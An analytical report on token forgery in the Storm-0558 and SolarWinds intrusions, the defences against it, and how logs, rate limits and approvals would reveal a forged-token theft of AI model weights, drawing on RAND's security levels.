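According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google rebuilt its login system after Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. The attackers had tried to learn how companies managed the keys for their login cookies, and Google later linked them to Storm-0558. Wherever possible, Google now gives each credential a unique identifier and records it in a database as proof that Google issued it. Google still uses some tokens that services accept without checking the database, but it has shortened how long they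 are valid.

If the database holds only identifiers, a forger who has seen one of Okafor's genuine tokens could copy its identifier into a false token with wider permissions. The identity provider can detect this forgery by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole token that changes if even one character does. The check still accepts stolen tokens, since the identity provider did issue them. It also accepts tokens from an identity provider that an intruder controls, as with MagicWeb.

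Faults also cause more disruption when a service refuses access than when it only raises an alert. In the earlier invented example, a service that refused every unmatched access would turn away about 200 genuine requests a day. The database therefore has to be more reliable than an ordinary log, and the company must decide whether, if it fails, services should lock staff out or accept unchecked tokens until someone repairs it.

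The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that database checking is not possible for outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity provider. For example, if Okafor uses her work account to log in to another company's travel-booking site, the site can't search the cloud company's database.

Giving the browser a reference instead of the token, as OAuth allows, overcomes part of this limit. Galluzzo and Regenscheid point out that the service then gets the token directly from the identity provider, so it may be able to detect tokens the provider never issued. This can work between organisations, so an outside service can confirm a login even if it can't look up every later request. This method protects the service only if the service refuses tokens that arrive through the browser.

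### Replacing keys and limiting their scope

Automatic rotation limits how long a stolen key is useful, though it doesn't prevent the theft. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests monthly rotation, with monitoring to confirm that it happens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a maximum of 30 days for a cloud key serving several customers, three months for one serving a single customer, and a year for a key on an organisation's own premises. If an intruder steals a 30-day key at a random moment, it will work for another 15 days on average, plus any period in which services accept both the old and new keys.

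Rotation works only if services stop accepting the old key, and Microsoft's services kept accepting its 2016 key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise providers to remove a retired key from the published list, destroy every copy, and consider watching for tokens that still refer to it. Services must also end any sessions that began with a forged token, because those sessions may not need the key again. An intruder who still controls the identity provider can steal the new key.

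Regular key rotation also helps an investigator decide which records to doubt. Suppose Okafor's company learns that someone copied its September key. If its logs record which key signed each token, the August entries remain as trustworthy as before, unless the intruder also had the August key. If the company had used a single key for seven years, it might have to doubt seven years of records.

Using a separate signing key for each customer limits what a forger can access with one stolen key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid want providers to give each key the narrowest reasonable scope and ensure that the key does not work outside that scope. The provider then has many more keys to store and replace. The limit also works only if the service receiving a token checks the key's scope, which Microsoft's mail service failed to do in 2023.

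The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that all of a provider's services use the same code to verify tokens. Microsoft had several code libraries for this in 2023, which made it harder to check tokens consistently and complicated the repair. A shared library lets a provider correct a mistake once, but a mistake in it affects every service that uses it.

### Keeping the signing key in hardware

An intruder who breaks into the identity provider can't easily copy a key from a hardware security module, but may still be able to use the module to sign false tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid treat both exposure of the signing function and theft of the key as threats.

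If an intruder can sign tokens with the hardware module but can't copy the key from it, the forging stops once the company removes the intruder. The module's signature count can also provide evidence of forgery. If the module counts 10,412 signatures in a day and the identity provider has records of only 10,400 tokens, 12 signatures are unaccounted for. The comparison would miss tokens forged with a copied key, because an intruder could sign them elsewhere without affecting either count.

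Galluzzo and Regenscheid require hardware protection for US government systems whose compromise would have a moderate or high impact. High-impact systems must use dedicated modules, but moderate-impact systems may instead use a secure chip in the server or confidential computing, in which the processor isolates the program and its key from the rest of the machine. Confidential computing can be faster or cheaper, but it gives an attacker more to target. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that traditional modules can't handle every workload and asks for isolated storage that releases keys as little as possible.

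The Board also advises providers to log all access to their identity systems and private keys, and to analyse those logs continuously. It recommends keeping the logs for as long as the key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires. Some especially valuable logs may need to be kept for ten years or more.

The meaning of "expires" would have mattered in the Storm-0558 case. The certificate for the stolen key expired on 4 April 2021. If Microsoft had counted two years from that date, it could have deleted the logs in April 2023, about two months before the State Department reported the intrusion. Microsoft's services accepted the key until mid-2023, so counting from then would have kept the logs until mid-2025. A company that follows this advice should count the two years from when the last service stops accepting the key.

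Even complete key-access logs might not identify the thief, because the account name they record also depends on a login. They would at least show when someone used or exported the key, which Microsoft could not establish.

### Why binding a token does not stop a forger

A bound token works only for someone who can prove possession of a particular secret key. Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, is an internet standard for this. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe it as a way to restrict who can send a token and to detect the replay of stolen ones. It works as follows:

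1. Okafor's portal creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The identity provider puts a fingerprint of the portal's public key in her access token and signs the token.
3. For each request, the portal sends the token with a short proof that it has signed with its private key. The proof contains the request's address and time.
4. The file store checks the identity provider's signature on the token and the portal's signature on the proof. It also checks that the key behind the proof matches the fingerprint in the token.

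A thief who copies the token cannot complete the last step without the portal's private key. An intruder who controls Okafor's laptop and can make the portal sign requests there could still use the token, so the Cyber Safety Review Board's statement that binding can eliminate token theft and replay is too strong in that case.

Someone with the identity provider's signing key can bypass the protection. The forger creates a new pair of keys, writes a token with Okafor's name and the fingerprint of the new public key, and signs it with the stolen key. The forger can then sign every proof correctly with the new private key, and the file store's checks all succeed. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the token is written K says (X ⇒ U), which means that a statement signed with the identity provider's key K lets key X speak for Okafor, and anyone who holds K can choose X.

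DPoP therefore does what it was designed to do, but it does not prevent forgery. It can still help reveal a forgery if the file store logs the fingerprint of the key used for each request. The company could compare each fingerprint with a separate list of keys belonging to Okafor's devices. An unfamiliar key might belong to a new laptop or to a forger, but the company would have something to investigate.

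Binding can stop a forger if the service learns the user's key independently of the token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a design in which the file store registers Okafor's hardware security key itself and asks her to use it when she logs in. A forged token can't change the key the file store has on record. Registering a new key must require more than a token, or the forger could register one. A related design uses a token that refers to a certificate the user controls, such as one on a smart card. If a separate authority issues the certificate in Okafor's name and the file store checks this, the forger needs that certificate too.

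Galluzzo and Regenscheid don't expect most organisations to use either design, even for many sensitive systems, because the extra step is inconvenient. They recommend that cloud companies offer the designs for higher-risk resources, including cases where a service doesn't trust another organisation's logins because they could be stolen or forged.

Amazon and Oracle customers have separate keys, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which relied on briefings from the companies. Amazon's cloud gives each of a customer's users or roles its own authentication key. Software derives narrower signing keys from it and signs each request so that the signature authorises only that action. Someone who copies a signed request can repeat it but can't, for example, alter it to read a different file. Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys and to sign every request.

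In these designs, an intruder can't use a single stolen token-signing key to act as every customer. But a customer can also let staff log in to Amazon's cloud with SAML tokens from the customer's own identity provider, the arrangement Reiner examined when he described Golden SAML. Those logins still depend on the customer's signing key, however carefully Amazon protects later requests.

### Linked tokens and hidden markers

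When Okafor logs in and her portal exchanges the first token for several others, ordinary logs may not show that the tokens all came from the same login. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends linking all tokens from one login and showing the links in customers' logs. An investigator who finds a suspicious file read could trace it to the login and find every other service that the same session reached.

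Linking helps expose a forgery because the forged token's chain should end in a login that the identity provider has no record of. A careful forger could copy the link identifier from one of Okafor's genuine logins, so the company should also check whether that login led to those tokens.

Some cloud companies put proprietary data in their tokens that outsiders don't know to include. If a token with a valid signature lacks this data, the company has reason to suspect forgery. The unusual lifetimes that Weinert noticed in SolarWinds tokens also gave reason to suspect forgery, though no one had designed them to. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that if Microsoft had checked for tokens that did not match the way it generated them, it could probably have stopped or detected Storm-0558 without the State Department's help.

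The Board warns that an intruder may discover and reproduce the marker. A fixed marker is easy to copy from a genuine token. A provider could compute the marker from each token's contents with a second secret key, stored away from the signing key, so that a forger would need both keys. Outside services couldn't check the marker unless the provider shared the second key or checked tokens for them. A faulty software update could omit the marker from genuine tokens, so the provider would need to investigate an alert before treating it as proof of an intrusion.

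### Splitting the signing key among several servers

In threshold signing, several servers must cooperate to sign a token, and no single server has the whole key. A simple version uses the RSA signature method. The ordinary signature is s = mᵈ mod N, where m is a number computed from the token's text, d is the private key and N is part of the public key. Suppose two servers hold secret numbers d₁ and d₂ that add up to d. Each raises m to the power of its own number, and multiplying the results gives the same signature:

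mᵈ¹ × mᵈ² = mᵈ¹⁺ᵈ² = mᵈ (mod N)

The servers never need to put d together. Services that receive the token need no changes, since they check an ordinary signature with an ordinary public key.

The two-server version fails if either server is down. More flexible schemes can, for example, let any three of five servers sign, so logins continue if two fail, and an intruder who takes over two still can't forge a token. The servers can also change their shares without changing the key. In the two-server version, one adds a random number to its share and the other subtracts the same number. The shares still add up to d, but a share stolen before the change doesn't work with one stolen afterwards.

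An intruder could still take over the computer that asks the servers to sign. PASTA, a design Agrawal and colleagues published in 2018, addresses this by making the servers check the user's password together as part of creating the token. An intruder who controls too few servers can't forge tokens or use a copied password database to test guesses offline.

Threshold signing requires the company to run more servers, which must exchange more messages for each login. The company must also keep the servers separate, which may be harder. If one administrator account can control all the servers, an intruder who takes over that account can collect the key shares as easily as a single key. Threshold signing also doesn't stop an intruder from stealing a token after the servers have validly issued it.

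### Public logs of issued tokens

An identity provider could also record each token in an append-only log, where nobody can change or delete an old entry without detection. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind for the certificates that identify websites. A token log could store hashes, because the tokens themselves would reveal users' names and might let a reader steal one that still worked.

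A log of tokens can use a hash tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. Changing any entry changes this final value. To prove that the log contains a particular token, the operator supplies one hash from each level of the tree. A log of a billion tokens has about 30 levels, so with 32-byte hashes the proof is about 960 bytes.

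If the file store requires proof that a token was logged, it will reject a forged token that isn't in the log. An intruder who logs the forgery leaves a permanent entry that the identity provider can compare with its own issuance records. This comparison is necessary because the log may accept anything with a valid signature, including a forgery. If nobody looks for unexplained entries, the log only preserves evidence for a later investigation.

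Outsiders can check a public log for changes, unlike the provider's private database. They must compare the final values they have seen, or a dishonest operator could show one version of the log to the file store and another to the identity provider. An intruder who alters the issuance records still could not remove the matching public entry.

The log's operator has to record every token and return a proof before the user can log in, so the log must be fast and almost always available. Even without names, the number and timing of entries could reveal when a company's staff work or when an emergency begins. A company might therefore prefer a private log run by a separate organisation, which would get less public scrutiny. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require tamper-resistant logs of token events but don't require providers to publish them.

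### Microsoft's reforms and the NIST draft

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023. SecurityWeek reported that the plan included moving signing keys to hardened hardware and encrypting them even while in use. By September 2024, Microsoft said that its consumer and business login systems generated, stored and automatically rotated their token-signing keys in a hardware security service, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.

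The next stage was to protect the machines that use the keys. In April 2025 Microsoft said it had moved its consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which run on shared hardware but protect their memory from the host computer. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) reported that Microsoft was still moving its business service, Entra ID. By November 2025 Microsoft had moved about 95 per cent of Entra ID's signing machines.

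Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. The summary gives no new figure for signing keys.

All these figures come from Microsoft. The 95 per cent is a share of machines, so it does not show how much of the risk remains. If the other 5 per cent could use the same keys, an intruder might need only one of those machines. Microsoft also does not know how Storm-0558 stole its key. Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, told The Hacker News that the changes address the methods "that we suspect the actor used".

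The reforms still correct known weaknesses, especially the lack of automatic rotation. But the figures, which concern where Microsoft stores and uses its keys, don't show whether its services would refuse a properly signed token that Entra ID had never issued. The actor-token flaw that Mollema reported in July 2025 could be exploited without a stolen key, so better key storage would not have prevented it.

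NIST's guidance is also unfinished. Galluzzo and Regenscheid published the initial draft on 22 December 2025, and NIST took comments until 30 January 2026. The guidance is voluntary unless another policy or a contract requires it. Its controls cover systems whose services rely on signed tokens, and it mentions systems that check tokens against a database mainly as an alternative.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid also recommend in the draft that tokens generally last no more than an hour, which helps mainly against theft. Their advice that services consider the circumstances of a request as well as the validity of the token is more useful against forgery. For instance, a service could accept an account's requests only from registered devices, as long as it checks the device independently of the token.

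### What would have changed in the two intrusions

The Cyber Safety Review Board writes that each of its eight mechanisms would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the Storm-0558 intrusion. The Board did not assess them against SolarWinds, where the signing keys belonged to the victims. In the SolarWinds column below, this report applies the Board's reasoning to that campaign's forged tokens.

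| Mechanism | SolarWinds | Storm-0558 |
|---|---|---|
| Database of issued tokens | Could have blocked the tokens, but only if cloud services could check with each victim's identity provider | Would probably have blocked the tokens, since Microsoft ran both the identity provider and the mail service |
| Automatic key rotation | Would have ended the use of a copied key, unless the intruders could steal the next one | Would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023 |
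| One key per customer | Little change, since victims already had their own keys | Would have limited each stolen key to one customer, if services checked its scope |
| Shared verification code | No change, since the tokens had the right key | With a correct check, would have protected business mailboxes but not personal ones |
| Isolated key hardware | Could have prevented copying, but perhaps not false signing while the intruders controlled the server | Might have prevented the theft, but nobody knows how it happened |
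| Tokens bound to a key named in the token | No protection against forgery | No protection against forgery, but could have spared investigators the search for stolen tokens |
| User's key registered separately with the service | Would have blocked a forger who had only the signing key | Would have blocked a forger who had only the signing key |
| Linked tokens | Could have helped to trace activity after a forged login | Would have helped customers trace mailbox reads to the forged token |
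| Hidden markers | Could have raised an alert if the victims added markers and someone checked them | Could have alerted Microsoft before the State Department did |
| Threshold signing | Would have forced the intruders to take over several servers | Might have prevented the theft, depending on how it happened |
| Append-only log of issued tokens | Would have blocked unlogged tokens if cloud services required proof, and exposed logged ones if the victims checked | Would have done the same if the mail service required proof and Microsoft checked the log |

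## What a log of model-weight reads would show under a forged token

Most reads of a model's weights come from software rather than from people like Okafor. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with more than 30 specialists. It lists five settings where a company has to protect its weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public online service for customers, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises.

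Programs do most of the reading of model weights. A training job saves the weights at intervals and loads them again after a failure. An inference server, which runs the model to answer requests, loads all of them when it starts. An evaluation run loads them to test the model. These programs normally log in with service accounts. A few engineers also read the files when they debug the model or study how it works. RAND observes that most uses don't require free access to the full weights, but much of the popular software for debugging and research gives it anyway.

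Suppose Okafor's company stores a trillion-parameter model as 400 files of 5 gigabytes each, 2 terabytes in all. Its inference servers load all 400 files 100 times a day using a service account called model-loader, so the file store records 40,000 file reads a day under that name. An intruder who forges a token for model-loader and copies the model once adds 400 reads to that day's total, an increase of 1 per cent.

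### What a storage service records

Large companies often keep such files in a cloud provider's storage service. Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists the fields the service can log for each request. The table shows the ones that matter most when a program presents an access token.

| Field | Content | Where the service gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the request arrived | Its own clock |
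| Operation and object path | For example, a read of weights/part-014 | The request that it carried out |
| Caller's address | Network address and port | The connection |
| Object ID, application ID and tenant | The account, the program and their organisation | The token |
| Token issuer | The identity provider that supposedly issued the token | The token |
| Token hash | A fingerprint of the token | Its own calculation from the token |
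| Authorisation result | Whether the account may read the file, and under which role | Its own rules, applied to the account in the token |

If an intruder used a forged token for model-loader to read the weights, the log would show the same account, program and issuer as a legitimate read. The authorisation result would correctly be "Granted", because model-loader is allowed to read the weights.

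The token hash lets an investigator group all the reads that used the same token, though it doesn't reveal which key signed it. If a suspicious read has the same hash as reads from a known inference server, someone probably copied that server's token or was working from the server itself. If the hash appears only in suspicious reads, the token may be a forgery, or a genuine one that the identity provider issued separately. If the provider kept hashes of the tokens it issued, the investigator could tell which by checking for a match.

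Some reads involve no such token, because Microsoft also lets a program authenticate with a key for the whole storage account. The log then contains a hash of that key. These reads have no issuance record even though no token was forged, so the company has to set them aside before it looks for forgeries.

Amazon's cloud, AWS, also takes the user name directly from the token. When someone logs in with SAML, AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records the value of the token's "saml:sub" field as the user name, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. The login gives the user temporary credentials for a role, and later reads appear under that role. AWS describes how an administrator can trace the role back to the SAML login that began the session, by searching for the login event with the same role and session name and the nearest time. If the token was forged, the search leads to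 a login event, but the company's own identity provider has no matching record of issuing the token.

The company must also have turned on the right logs. AWS's *Logging data events* classifies reading a stored object as a "data event", and customers choose which of these events to log with settings called event selectors.

### How weights differ from mailboxes

The State Department caught Storm-0558 with a rule that flagged an unfamiliar application opening its mailboxes. A company could write a similar rule for reads of its model weights, and in some ways that would be easier.

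| | Mailboxes | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reader | The owner of the mailbox | Service accounts |
| Accounts with access | Every member of staff, each to their own mail | Few, if the company restricts access |
| Usual locations | Offices, homes, hotels and phones | Known servers in a few data centres |
| What a thief needs | Perhaps a single message | Hundreds of gigabytes or more |

Even at 100 kilobytes each, the 60,000 emails that Storm-0558 took from the State Department would total 6 gigabytes, about 1/300 the size of the model in the example. An official may also legitimately read mail from an airport, but model-loader should never connect from one. The file store can accept requests for the weights only from listed servers, whatever name is in the token. The forger then has to break into one of those servers, or into a machine that can relay requests through them.

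The number of machine reads makes a forged read hard to identify. Investigators can ask a person whether she opened a file on Tuesday night, and she might remember, but they can't check model-loader's reads this way. Model-loader also reads files at all hours, so a copy made under its name at three in the morning would not stand out.

The company can still check why each read happened, because a scheduling program with its own records usually starts the inference servers and training jobs that read the weights. If the scheduler started 100 servers on Tuesday and the file store sent out 101 full sets of weights, one set is unexplained. This comparison works even if every token looks valid, provided the forger can't alter the scheduler's records.

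Real counts are less regular because a server may fail halfway through loading and start again, or fetch one large file in many pieces, each with its own log entry. Counting bytes is more reliable than counting entries. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* includes a query that totals the reads and the bytes read from each storage container. An intruder could still take four files a day for 100 days, which would add only 0.01 per cent to the daily total.

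### Forged tokens in RAND's list of attacks

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. One category covers compromising existing credentials, for example by deceiving an employee, guessing a password or finding one in published code. Another covers attacks on the access control system itself, and RAND cites the forged tokens of the SolarWinds campaign as an example. A stolen signing key would also fit an entry in the overlap between the two categories, which covers secret material that undermines a whole protocol.

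The categories need different defences, because protecting Okafor's credentials doesn't stop a forger. RAND warns that an attacker who compromises the authority that issues credentials may gain far more access than they had before. It expects that only a few states can break the underlying encryption, and describes compromising the authority as the more common route.

Several of the other attacks RAND describes would not appear in the log of the main file store. An attacker could steal a temporary copy that a researcher made and forgot, or old versions of the weights that a training run left on a less secure server. An attacker could also query the model many times and use the answers to infer some of its weights or to train an imitation. RAND's specialists disagreed widely about how practical it is to infer weights this way. A log with no suspicious reads therefore shows only that nobody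 is known to have taken the weights from that store.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's approach to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models, and identify 44 ways of obtaining them. They point out that a company can gather its weights on secured servers, whereas these insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An access log can therefore cover the weights much more completely than the insights. But someone who obtains the weights can learn some of the methods that produced them, so a company that finds an unexplained read may have lost some of those methods as well as the model.

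### What RAND's security levels ask for

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker. It offers them as a guide, not a compliance standard. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it.

| Level | Intended to withstand | Logs and monitoring | Access to the weights | Limits on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Account and time of each access | Relevant groups of staff | None listed |
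| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Every sensitive action, in a log that nobody can edit | Relevant staff, with hardware security keys | None listed |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Automatic search for anomalies, with manual checks | Restricted software interfaces; no more than 20 people able to make copies | For some types of access, such as 1% of the weights' size a year |
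| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Logs protected by hardware; an alert for any unfamiliar behaviour | Simple, specialised hardware between the weights and the outside | For all connections, such as 5% of the weights' size a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | As SL4 | Nobody may work with the system alone | Such as 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network, after review |

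The SL2 log stops an intruder from changing an entry later but, like the SL1 log, it records a forged name the same way as a genuine one. The measures from SL3 upwards help more against forgery because many of them examine what the account did. At SL4, RAND wants every communication with the protected system to match one of a small set of known behaviours. This is conceivable for a file store that a few programs use in a few ways, though it would be impractical for email.

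RAND's specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the rest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5.

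It is harder to establish which of these measures AI developers have in place. RAND cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 policies, which tie safety requirements to a model's capabilities, but says such policies had not yet set out concrete security plans. (Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.) Many of RAND's specialists understood that companies had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more cautious about their own lower levels, writing that most leading developers "might already be implementing" them. Since none of this amounts to an inspection, an investigator would still need the approval records for the night in question, even if a company had promised to require two approvals. Such a promise is evidence of the company's intentions.

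### How long a copy takes

A forger can put any name in a token but still has to transfer the model weights. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will take a smaller version of the weights. Rounding each parameter to four bits reduces a trillion-parameter model to 500 gigabytes, and models still perform decently in this form.

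| Connection speed | Full copy, 2 terabytes | Four-bit copy, 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

Suppose the file store's log shows the model-loader account reading all 400 files between 01:00 and 05:30. The scheduler started no servers then, and a counter at the edge of the company's network recorded an extra 2 terabytes going to an unfamiliar address. The company can conclude that a copy of the model has very probably left its network, though it doesn't know who used the account.

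Reads from the file store need not match the data leaving the company in size or timing. An intruder who makes the four-bit version before sending it needs a computer inside the network that can read the full files. The file store would then send 2 terabytes, but only 500 gigabytes would leave the company. The intruder might also keep the copy inside for weeks before sending it. RAND says that in some model designs even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the four-bit copy is 125 gigabytes, which would take 17 minutes to send at the highest speed in the table.

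How much a stolen copy stands out also depends on where the company measures outgoing data. Microsoft warns that its storage service's figure for outgoing data includes data that stays within its cloud as well as data sent to outside clients. In the example, ordinary loading accounts for 200 terabytes a day, so a stolen copy would raise that figure by 1 per cent. The same copy would stand out much more at the edge of the network, where most normal traffic is the model's answers. But if the intruder copied the files to another customer's storage in the same cloud, the data might never pass the company's own counter.

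Slow copying defeats an alarm based on volume. An intruder who spreads the 2 terabytes over 90 days sends about 22 gigabytes a day. If the company normally sends out 2 terabytes a day, the theft adds about 1 per cent, an increase that a busy afternoon could also cause. Carrying the data out on a disk doesn't affect the network counter.

### Limits that a forger can multiply

A fixed limit on outgoing data works against slow copying because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the copying. RAND gives the example of a server that can send only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, the four-bit copy would take more than 140 years to send.

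RAND also suggests that approved researchers could each have a monthly quota, for example 1 gigabyte, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need nearly 42 years to take the four-bit copy, but a forger using all 50 accounts could finish in ten months. The quota depends on the name in the token, so a company worried about forgery also needs a limit on the total from all accounts. RAND recommends such a limit, and at SL4 it wants hardware to enforce it, for instance with cables that can't carry more.

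The total has to be small, because 5 per cent of 2 terabytes is 100 gigabytes a year, a fifth of the four-bit copy. RAND therefore advises companies to set the limit as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. For this model, that would reduce the 5 per cent to at most 10 gigabytes a year.

RAND's specialists debated these limits heatedly. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Which view is right probably depends on the system. A server that only returns text to customers sends out little data compared with the size of the weights, but researchers who study the model's internal calculations may need to export far more.

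### Machines that prove what they are

Some computers can use a chip with its own secret key to prove which machine they are and what software they are running, which is called attestation. If the file store requires attestation, a forged token is not enough to read the weights, because the request must also come from an approved machine.

RAND describes a stronger arrangement for SL4 that uses confidential computing. The weights stay encrypted with a key that exists only in the processor's isolated area, and only a program that the company has checked in advance can run there. That program decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns only the answer. A forger who copied the files from the store would get only encrypted data. The access record would still show a read, but the company would have much less reason to fear that someone could run the model.

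Ordinary encryption gives weaker protection. Many companies encrypt stored files and keep the decryption keys in a separate key service. If that service accepts tokens from the same identity provider, the forger can make a second token and request the key. The encryption of the files is therefore weak evidence that the forger couldn't read them, and an investigator should find out what the key service required before it released a key.

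In mid-2024, RAND's specialists overwhelmingly supported confidential computing but did not consider it ready for everyday use on the processors that run AI models. The versions available for them at the time did not protect against physical attacks. Attestation also fails if an intruder takes control of an approved machine through a flaw in its approved software.

### A second person's approval

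At SL3, RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve every deliberate copy of the full weights. Nobody could approve 40,000 file reads a day, so approval for routine loading has to cover a job, such as starting 20 servers with a particular model. The company can then compare the reads with the approved jobs.

If both people log in through the same identity provider, their approvals are not independent, because a forger could request a copy as Okafor and approve it as her manager. To count as separate evidence, the approval should be signed with a hardware key registered with the approval system rather than the identity provider, or the approver should confirm it in person. RAND also warns about emergency accounts that can open everything, including the encryption keys. A forged token for such an account might need no approval.

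A delay can help even when approvals are forged. At SL4, RAND asks for at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the software that guards the weights and adopting it. A forger can approve a change as several employees in one night, but the real employees may notice the next morning, before the change is adopted, that the log shows approvals they never gave.

RAND's list of measures also includes decoys. The company puts a false set of weights on a server that no employee has reason to use, and any read of those files raises an alarm. This evidence holds even if the token is forged, because the server records which file it sent and no account has an innocent reason to read it. Many of RAND's specialists still thought decoys were ineffective. An intruder who already knows where the real files are doesn't need to open the decoys.

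### When an intruder controls the measurements

A forger who can act as an administrator could tamper with network counters, job records and approval systems as well as the access log. These sources may then agree only because the intruder controls them all, in which case they don't independently confirm each other.

At SL4, RAND recommends sending the logs through a one-way hardware link to a separate network, so that nobody on the main network can edit entries that have already crossed. The link can't correct a false measurement, so if an intruder reprograms the counter, the separate network will store the wrong number. A company gets better protection from two counters that different people manage with different logins, such as one at its own network boundary and another that its internet provider runs.

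### Known leaks of model weights

By mid-2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024, but does not describe either leak as a theft by forged token.

The public record would be a poor guide to how often forgers steal model weights. Many of the national security specialists RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that logged only account names might also have lost its weights to a forger and recorded only what looked like ordinary heavy use of the model-loader account.

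## Deciding who read the weights: employee, insider or outside intruder

Suppose Okafor's company gets an alert that her account read part 14 of the model's weights at 03:12 one morning. To find out who did it, the company has to trace the read from the account in the log to the token, the machine and the person, and perhaps to an organisation or a state. Each level needs its own evidence. The table lists the levels and what investigators concluded about the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service.

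| Level | Question | Useful evidence | Answer for the 2023 intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Whose name did the service record? | Access records | The owners of the mailboxes |
| Token | Who made the token? | Issuance records, signing key | A forger, with high confidence |
| Machine | Which computer sent the request? | Network addresses, seized servers | Proxy servers and other rented machines |
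| Person | Who was operating the computer? | Possession of the device, interviews, payments | Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board name nobody |
| Organisation | Whom was that person working with? | Servers, tools and methods from earlier intrusions | Storm-0558, a distinct group |
| State | Did a government direct or support the work? | Choice of targets, secret intelligence | China, in the Board's assessment |

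Investigators don't have to work through the levels in order. Microsoft linked the intrusion to Storm-0558 while it still mistakenly thought the group was using stolen tokens. That mistake did not undermine the identification, because the two conclusions were based on different evidence.

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's label for a set of intrusions that appear to come from the same people. The label doesn't identify those people or their employer.

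### How investigators identified Storm-0558

The account names in the mail logs belonged to the victims, so they showed whose mail the intruder wanted but not who the intruder was. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests that the victims' seniority and the timing, just before Blinken's trip to Beijing, may partly explain the intrusion. But more than one government might have wanted to read that mail.

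Microsoft says its analysts linked the intrusion to the group through methods they had seen it use before. The Cyber Safety Review Board says they also used servers associated with the group. Many of these servers ran SoftEther, a proxy program. They answered connections in a characteristic way, and their security certificates expired on 31 December 2037 and left out the program's name. Anyone can run SoftEther, but these features and the intruder's behaviour together helped Microsoft identify the group's machines.

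From 15 May 2023, the group also used separate servers to replay tokens and communicate with Microsoft's services. These servers displayed a login page the group had made, and Microsoft saw only two versions of it. The last of the servers shut down on 4 July, about a day after Microsoft finished blocking the stolen key, which supports the link between the servers and the forged tokens.

The government could demand the disk image mentioned earlier because the server's provider was a US company. The image gave investigators information from the intruder's side about the group's attempts to break in and what it did afterwards. The FBI and CISA analysed it separately. Microsoft also obtained the malware that the group used to sign its tokens, which connected the forgery to the group's own tools in a way that a log of mailbox reads could not.

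The intruder's working hours suggested a location but did not prove one. Microsoft plotted the group's activity from April to July 2023 and found that its core hours ran from midnight to 09:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. That is an ordinary working day in China, from 08:00 to 17:00, while in Moscow it would start at 03:00. But Singapore and Western Australia keep the same time as China, and an intruder could deliberately work another region's hours.

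Microsoft had not seen Storm-0558 forge tokens before, but older intrusions made the forgery less surprising. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the group behind Operation Aurora, which Google linked to Storm-0558, had a record of forging tokens to read people's email. Google also linked Storm-0558 to a 2011 intrusion at the security company RSA, in which the intruders stole secret keys used to generate login codes.

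Microsoft expressed high confidence that Storm-0558 operates as its own group, despite minimal overlaps with other Chinese groups. It expressed only moderate confidence that the group is based in China, which is a weaker claim than saying it works for the Chinese government. The confidence levels can differ because an analyst can recognise the same servers and habits in two intrusions without knowing where the operators are.

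The Cyber Safety Review Board quotes Microsoft's description of the group as "China-based" but omits Microsoft's qualifier, "moderate confidence". The Board had other sources, some anonymous, for its own assessment that the group is affiliated with the Chinese state. The FBI and CISA judged the campaign "consistent with" a sophisticated state actor, which does not exclude other explanations.

Investigators of a weights theft might have less evidence to identify the thief. Storm-0558's working hours emerged over four months, but a thief with a fast connection could copy the trillion-parameter model in one night. Investigators would also learn little from the choice of target, because a criminal, a rival company and several governments might all want the weights.

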